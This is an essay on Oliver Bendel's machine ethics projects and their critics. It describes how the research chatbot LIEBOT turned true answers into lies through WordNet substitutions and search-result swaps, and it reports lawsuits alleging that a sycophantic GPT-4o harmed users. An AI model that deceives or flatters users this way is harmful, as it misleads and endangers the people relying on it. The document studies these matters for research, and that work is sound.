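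LIEBOT made one kind of targeted word substitution using WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. Starting from "car", the program climbed one level to "motor vehicle" and another to "self-propelled vehicle". It then went down a different branch to "locomotive" and then "electric locomotive". This turned a true sentence about a car into a false one about an electric locomotive. An earlier version climbed only one level, but the substitutes were often too similar to the original word.

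Another version used the search engine Yahoo. When a user asked in summer 2016 who the president of the United States was, LIEBOT sent the question to Yahoo and received the name Barack Obama. It then searched for that name, took another from the "People also search for" section, and answered Donald Trump. The trick works only because one person holds the office at a time. If the user had asked LIEBOT to name anyone who had ever been president, replacing Obama with George W. Bush would have produced another true answer. Bendel, Schwegler and Richards therefore describe some of the strategies as experiments that may or may not produce an untruth.

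The team set LIEBOT to lie in about 80 per cent of cases, and its avatar blushed or grew a long nose depending on the lying strategy. The newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* tested it for hours. Asked who Angela Merkel was, LIEBOT replied that she was the German chancellor and the best rapper in the world. Bendel could not explain this answer offhand, although the program was simple and did not learn. Its answers depended on several outside services, and he found it had become largely unpredictable.

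### Can a program without intentions lie?

Raúl Rojas argued in a 2013 essay that robots do not know the truth and therefore cannot lie. Bendel, Schwegler and Richards respond by asking what else to call it when a machine intentionally distorts the truth. They assume the distortion is intentional, which a sceptic would dispute. Hammwöhner, in *Können Computer lügen?* (2003), had already treated intentional states as necessary, though not sufficient, for speaking sensibly of lying computers.

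In the 2018 chapter, Bendel replies more carefully. He writes that machines have no consciousness but may have an intention in the sense of a goal. Anyone who dislikes the word "lying", he argues, must at least admit that the machine tells untruths, and may take the word as a metaphor. *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, a chapter by Bendel and Kreis in a Swiss study on social robots, quotes the German dictionary Duden, which defines lying as telling an untruth consciously and intentionally. A programmed goal might count as an intention, but Bendel and Kreis also say that robots lack consciousness in the strict sense, so LIEBOT does not lie by Duden's definition.

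*Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, a Robophilosophy web post on the project, offers the better answer that LIEBOT lies on behalf of its creators. The intention then belongs to people who can be held accountable. They need not foresee each falsehood, just as someone who turns a signpost round deceives travellers he will never meet. This also fits Bendel's later idea of a proxy machine.

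Bendel gives a scientific and a practical reason for building a lying chatbot. The scientific reason is that ethics studies evil as well as good, so machine ethics may build an immoral machine in the laboratory to study it. Whether the machine should leave the laboratory is a separate question, and only about 50 people who had asked by email received access to LIEBOT. The practical reason is that programs were writing more and more online text, and a lying chatbot could show how an operator or a hostile intruder might distort it. Schwegler's thesis therefore advises developers to use reliable sources and protect their knowledge bases, and explains how users can recognise lying machines.

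The advice to developers is sound, and LIEBOT illustrates it well, since a true answer became false as it passed through several services. The project is weaker as a study of deception. The testers had asked for a lying chatbot, so they were on their guard, and hardly anyone would believe that Merkel was a rapper. The weather report that adds one degree is a more dangerous Munchausen machine because nobody would notice the difference.

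### A robot that interrupts itself

GOODBOT's first rule was to make clear that it is a machine. Bendel suggested that social robots, which are built to keep people company, teach them or guide them, should similarly pause sometimes and stress that they are only machines. He calls this a "V-effect", after the *Verfremdungseffekt* that the playwright Bertolt Brecht used to break the illusion on stage so that audiences would think about what they were watching. According to Straumann, Bendel told the *Rheinische Post* in March 2016 that within 20 years people would live with robots, talk to them and love them.

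Bendel and Kreis explain that a robot could produce the effect by changing its shape, making a sound or saying that it is not human. This should disturb the illusion that a person is present and that the robot has the feelings it displays. They add that nobody has studied whether the effect wears off, and that it may disturb the relationship between the robot and its user. The second worry is only partly an objection, because the effect is meant to cause some disturbance.

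There is reason to doubt that the reminder would achieve much. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months. She knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Bendel and Kreis also consider a fuller announcement. The robot would say that it is only a machine, but that it may be connected to a cloud, that people with their own interests are behind it, and that staff may read the conversation afterwards. In an extreme case, the police could come to the user's door. This announcement is more useful than the bare reminder because it gives users a reason to keep some things to themselves. But it may also lead someone who is suicidal to say nothing, and then a system like GOODBOT cannot help them.

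### What language models changed

A large language model responds to whole passages, so it can often handle wording that no designer listed. It may well recognise what the man who gave away his dog is saying. Even so, Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, another web post, says that most of GOODBOT's strategies, from offering support to giving an emergency number, still seem effective, though it cites no figures for this.

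In the post, Bendel is more doubtful about connecting a chatbot to an automatic police call, an idea he had discussed in 2013. He mentions many risks and the difficulty of doing this for millions of users. Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. If one conversation in 1,000 involved real danger, and the system caught every such case but also raised the alarm in 1 per cent of the others, about ten out of eleven calls would be false.

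Bendel does not count every language model that produces falsehoods as a Munchausen machine. When a model hallucinates (makes up something false and presents it as fact), there is no intent, or at least hardly any that one could prove. He thinks manipulated chatbots come very close to LIEBOT. The post on manipulated chatbots also says that ChatGPT and similar systems pursue a political agenda, but gives no evidence for this.

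Intent is hard to establish from outside, but LIEBOT's design suggests a more practical test, which is whether better sources correct a chatbot's false answers. LIEBOT first found an answer that was probably true and then changed it. A hallucinating model has no such step, so better sources may correct it, but they would not correct a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to falsify what it finds.

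Operators can also use instructions to improve a chatbot, which Bendel calls moral prompt engineering. Myriam Rellstab presented interim results in May 2024, and the finished chatbot is called Miss Tammy, a play on "taming". *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering* (Rellstab and Bendel, 2025) explains how Rellstab built it from GPT-4o with a budget of at most 500 dollars. She gave it the role of a coach and mentor for teenagers and 50 instructions on how to answer. She also added sample dialogues and rules for polite online behaviour published by Swiss schools, which the chatbot could consult.

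In tests with pupils aged 14 to 16, Miss Tammy did significantly better than the standard GPT-4o in politeness, appropriateness and clarity. Rellstab and Bendel designed it for quarrels and rude messages, so the tests do not show how it would handle a suicidal pupil. It is also less predictable than GOODBOT, whose designers could look up exactly which words earned points. A language model interprets its instructions and may interpret them differently next time. *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering* compares the tamed model to a house cat, which can still scratch.

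Courts now face cases much like those in the student's test. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven suits on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims that include wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI took their concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively. The company's statement also highlighted measures it had taken concerning children (Fortune, 2026).

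The plaintiffs in the seven suits allege that ChatGPT went along with users, which is almost the opposite of the fault the student found in the chatbots of 2012, which brushed users off. More politeness would not fix this, because a chatbot that flatters users is already polite. The most relevant of Bendel's rules is the seventh, which would have the chatbot send people back to reality after a while. But the Telepolis article describes no mechanism for it, and in 2013 Bendel made an exception for users who are discussing real problems, because the second rule then takes over. Someone in despair who talked to GOODBOT for hours would therefore not be sent back to reality, and would depend on the points score to bring up the helpline.

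## How technologists and philosophers responded

Searches found no review of *Die Moral in der Maschine*, and the only citation they found is by Bendel himself, who lists it in Telepolis. The known responses are therefore to his work in general. In 2016 they came mostly from journalists and politicians, and philosophers responded a few years later.

### The press and the car makers

Four days after Straumann announced the book, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story on self-driving cars. It quoted Bendel alongside Dieter Zetsche, the head of Daimler, and Sebastian Thrun, a Google researcher and pioneer of driverless cars. Bendel distrusted the industry's optimism and said it would be disastrous to leave complex moral decisions to machines. The *St. Galler Tagblatt* repeated his doubts in its report from the Geneva motor show.

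Journalists also asked Bendel about jobs and nursing. He told the magazine *Strom* that a care robot and a human carer should work in tandem, because the robot cannot give warmth and the carer can step in when it makes a mistake. In a talk at the Swiss stock exchange that February, he presented his decision trees and suggested that trading computers might be given morals too. Straumann was writing for Bendel's university, so her posts are a better record of where he appeared than of what readers thought of him.

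In Straumann's summaries, the technologists do not directly address Bendel's objection, which would apply even to a driverless car that was popular and worked perfectly. Lotta Jakobsson of Volvo said that most people did not yet accept autonomous driving because they lacked experience of it, and she expected this to change within five to ten years. Thrun recalled that hundreds of people had told him a driverless car was impossible.

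Raúl Rojas, who was developing autonomous cars in Berlin, discussed such a choice in the interview that APuZ reprinted. The writer Thea Dorn had raised the case of a car that runs over a retired couple to spare a mother and child. Rojas replied that the people who build the system are responsible and should prevent such situations with minimum distances, lower speeds and light materials. Each measure would make a forced choice rarer or less deadly. But Rojas only hoped that they would be enough, and he did not say what the car should do if they were not.

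### What Bendel told the Bundestag

Before its hearing of 22 June 2016, the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs sent out eleven questions, many of them about jobs, growth and regulation. Bendel answered them all in writing. He suggested that Germany might need a quota for robots in companies and a tax on robots that replace employees. He also wrote that companies that profit from using many robots and few workers should share those profits with society, for example through an unconditional basic income.

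The quota would be hard to apply. Bendel himself pointed out that companies can copy software robots at will, and he cited a forecast in a World Economic Forum report that two thirds of job losses would be in offices and administration. If an insurer runs a thousand copies of one claims program, it is unclear whether it has one robot or a thousand.

The committee also asked how automated decisions could be neutral and transparent. Bendel doubted that they could be satisfactorily neutral in complex settings. He recommended that the machine provide an analysis and a person then decide. He had little objection to police software that predicts where crimes will happen, but saw a problem when it singled out people against whom there was no evidence. Publishing the source code might create only sham transparency, since few people can read it, though experts could explain it to the public.

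The two-step procedure suits an official who has time to disagree with the machine, but it offers less protection if the official handles a hundred recommendations a day and signs them all.

Bendel gave the committee two arguments against handing moral decisions to machines. People may lose the ability to make such decisions themselves, and when a machine's decision kills someone, the bereaved cannot direct their anger or grief at it. The second argument is weaker, because the bereaved can still be angry with the people behind the machine. Bendel himself wanted such people to answer for automation, the politicians and managers who push it through more than the programmers. He expected little from professional codes of ethics, which he called a toothless tiger because computer scientists need not join the societies that issue them.

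When asked about an expert commission on ethics, Bendel supported the idea but wanted the commission to argue scientifically, and he objected to the large role such bodies give to moral theology. The transport ministry's commission on automated driving disappointed him, and in a note to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* he complains that its members included an auxiliary bishop but no machine ethicist. His complaint about expertise is reasonable, but the commission's ban on ranking victims by age or sex is close to his own view and can be justified without scripture.

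### A strange new subject of morality

In early 2018 Bendel wrote in APuZ, a publication of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, that some machines are new and strange "subjects of morality", meaning they can be the source of moral acts. Unlike an animal, such a machine can compare its options and choose by a moral rule or by the expected consequences. But it has no will, so he does not consider it good or evil, and he hesitates even to say it has duties.

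Bendel does not think people owe robots anything. In his view, someone who smashes a robot wrongs at most the person who owns it or cares about it. He says he would change his mind if robots could one day feel or suffer, or had some kind of will to live. This is his reason for denying robots rights, which he did not give in his 2016 essay.

He dismisses the question of whether anyone should pursue machine ethics by asking whether one should pursue particle physics. He writes that researchers should perhaps build the "atom bomb of machine ethics" in a laboratory and leave it there, though he admits it might be too hard to keep locked up.

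A woman at a panel discussion in Hamburg had attacked this attitude in November 2017. According to Bendel's notes in *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, she told him that a German must not create evil in order to study it, and that he was a Nazi if he did. He replies that his personal morality forbids any project that harms people or animals. LIEBOT hardly deserved the comparison, but Bendel's mention of the atom bomb makes her worry easier to understand, because a researcher's good intentions are of little use once a dangerous machine has left the laboratory.

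### Where machine ethics belongs

Janina Loh, a philosopher then at the University of Vienna, points out that Bendel puts machine ethics on the same level as human ethics, even though he accepts the traditional view that ethics is usually about human morality. Loh treats robot ethics as both a special field and an applied branch of machine ethics. Bendel was still undecided in 2018, when he wrote in APuZ that machine ethics is a counterpart to human ethics, or perhaps only an exceptional case of applied ethics.

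In the essay collection *Maschinenethik*, Rath, Krotz and Karmasin (2019) also favour applied ethics. They conclude that machines raise new moral questions but do not require a new ethical theory. For them, machine ethics is always an ethics of human beings with regard to machines. On this view, anyone judging a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds is judging the people who designed and use it.

Bendel's main argument for giving machine ethics a separate status is that its researchers build things. This is a real difference in method, but it does not determine what the discipline studies. Experimental economists, for example, build artificial markets in the laboratory and still study human choices.

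Loh's article *Roboterethik*, which does not name Bendel, allows machines a limited form of moral agency. Loh follows the American authors Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who distinguish two levels below full human morality. A machine with operational morality remains entirely under the control of its designers and users. Loh's example is Kismet, a robot that moves its ears, eyes and lips in response to a human voice. A machine with functional morality can itself assess and respond to a moral problem. An example is MedEthEx, a program that applies principles of medical ethics. LADYBIRD would probably count as operational, which fits Bendel's later description of a machine that carries out other people's morality.

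Loh also proposes "responsibility networks", in which everyone involved bears responsibility according to their abilities. In road traffic, for example, the manufacturer is responsible for making sure the car works properly, and the driver is responsible for its moral choices. Others can be responsible for the car, but it cannot take the driver's place. Loh therefore opposes having manufacturers build in a standard reaction to dilemmas, and suggests that drivers record their moral views beforehand, perhaps in a questionnaire.

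The proposal respects the driver but neglects the pedestrian, who never agreed to the driver's answers. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn has a better approach for roads, arguing in APuZ that traffic needs rules that bind everyone because no road user can escape the technology.

Bendel has a similar idea for the home, a "morality menu" in which owners choose their machine's moral settings. The idea led to an argument at a workshop about whether an owner could let a vacuum cleaner torment cats. Bendel answers in *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* that the menu must not break the law. His students wanted to let the machine kill spiders. He considers this wish immoral but would allow it, perhaps after the owner has given a reason.

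### Misselhorn's case for artificial moral agents

Misselhorn's essay in APuZ comes directly before Bendel's and does not cite him. In it, she sets out the conditions under which a machine could act morally, which Bendel's popular essays never do in detail. She argues that an agent must be the source of its own behaviour and be able to act for reasons.

A machine meets the first condition in a simple form if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to changes and can start an activity without direct human intervention. To explain reasons, Misselhorn uses a model that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason combines a belief with a desire or another favourable attitude. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants a book and believes it is there. Some programs have internal states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions, and Misselhorn considers this enough for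 acting for reasons in a functional sense.

If the reasons are moral, the machine is a simple moral agent. A care system might hold the patient's autonomy as a value, conclude that something is violating it, and act to restore it. Misselhorn does not think such a system equals a human being. It has no consciousness or free will and cannot reflect on its values, so it acts morally without bearing moral responsibility.

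In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018), an introduction to the field, Misselhorn gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird and then a spider. She mentions a prototype with an optional "kill button" for spiders. The example closely resembles LADYBIRD, but she does not name Bendel in the text of her introduction.

LADYBIRD might fail Misselhorn's test. Bendel writes the moral reasons beside the decision tree for human designers to read, but the robot receives only the instruction to stop. Its detection of the insect might count as a belief, but nothing in it clearly amounts to valuing the insect's life. If the instruction itself counted as the favourable attitude, a lift door that reopens when it touches an arm would also be a moral agent, and the term would be far too broad. So what Bendel calls a simple moral machine is not necessarily a moral agent for Misselhorn.

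She also answers the objection that only the programmer makes moral decisions. Chess programs play better than the people who wrote them, and the developers of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, could not dictate its moves. This is a good argument about systems that learn, but it hardly applies to a vacuum cleaner with a few fixed rules. Unpredictability is also not enough for morality, since LIEBOT was unpredictable.

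Misselhorn thinks that whether people should use such machines depends on the field. She most favours care systems, which can adapt to the values of the person at home, and sees fundamental moral objections to autonomous weapons and cars. Bendel reached a similar view of cars and weapons without a theory of agency.

### Weber, Brieger and the comparison with artificial intelligence

Karsten Weber, who headed a laboratory for technology assessment and applied ethics in Regensburg, rejects machine ethics. In his chapter in the collection by Rath and colleagues, he calls it senseless both as a concept and in substance. The chapter's title describes autonomy and morality as things people ascribe to one another. One possible argument from there to his conclusion is that we call people moral as part of holding them to account, and we cannot hold a machine such as a vacuum cleaner to account.

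Julchen Brieger, a researcher at the University of Leipzig, argues in the same collection that no machine can act as Kant requires. According to the editors, she thinks this also settles the question of an autonomous machine ethics. Kant distinguished between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price only because honesty is good for business acts in accordance with duty, but his action has no moral worth. For Kant, a moral agent must also be able to give itself the law it follows, whereas a programmed machine gets its law from somebody else.

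The editors' summaries of the two chapters do not mention Bendel, though he is an obvious target. He had recommended rule-based systems for duty ethics, and in 2017 he published the paper *Towards Kant Machines* with Schwegler and Richards.

Bendel's defence in *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* first appeared online in August 2018. It replies to critics in general, and its bibliography lists neither Weber nor Brieger. Bendel argues that these critics, like the early critics of artificial intelligence, fail to recognise a metaphor or a future aim.

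The comparison answers Brieger only if one gives up the claim she denies. If "machine morality" is a metaphor, a machine can simulate a dutiful person without acting from duty, just as a chess program can win without wanting to. Bendel already accepts much of this, since he says that machines have no good or evil will. He and Brieger would then disagree only about the future, where he leaves open a "strong" machine ethics that aims at real morality. The progress of artificial intelligence does not support that possibility, because playing better chess never required a program to have a particular motive.

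To rule out machine ethics as a whole, Brieger also needs the premise that Kant's account of morality is right. Even if no machine can be a Kantian agent, people can still design one to produce good consequences, and someone who judges acts by their results does not care whether the machine has a motive.

The comparison is a weaker answer to Weber's charge. It shows that a word can be applied to machines as well as people without becoming nonsense, which answers the crudest version of his complaint. But a metaphor can make sense and still add nothing. An engineer can describe LADYBIRD completely as a vacuum cleaner that stops when its sensors detect a certain pattern, and Weber could ask what anyone learns by also calling it moral.

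In another reply, published in APuZ, Bendel writes that some people refuse to say that machines make decisions, but that such an extreme position makes it difficult to talk about machines at all. He asks whether there are robots that play football, and answers that in a certain sense there are not. The example shows that people readily describe machines as doing what humans do, but a goal, like a win at chess, is easier to verify than a moral act.

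Bendel's best answer to Weber is the annotated decision tree, which shows a designer's moral reasons so that others can object to them. The word "moral" is useful there because it exposes a human decision, which supports the view of Rath and colleagues that machine ethics is about people. The comparison with artificial intelligence therefore supports Bendel's vocabulary better than his claim to a separate discipline.

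### From popular essays to a handbook

Bendel defended machine ethics in the *Handbuch Maschinenethik* (2019), a reference work he edited for the academic publisher Springer VS. His chapter sets out the field's foundations and gives first philosophical and then practical reasons for having it, whereas the popular essays had mostly asked whether machines could have morals. The publisher's page for the revised chapter at one point listed 419 accesses and one citation, though this may omit citations of the 2018 version or the finished book.

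Bendel's work also reached researchers outside the German-speaking debate. Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues cite him in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, their 2020 survey of attempts to build moral machines, though the citation alone doesn't show that they accepted his account.

Leonie Seng, who had written about the fear of robots for the collection by Rath and colleagues, completed a dissertation in 2023 that covers the history of machine morality and the moral status of technical systems. One section discusses the place of machine ethics among the branches of applied ethics, the point on which Loh had disagreed with Bendel.
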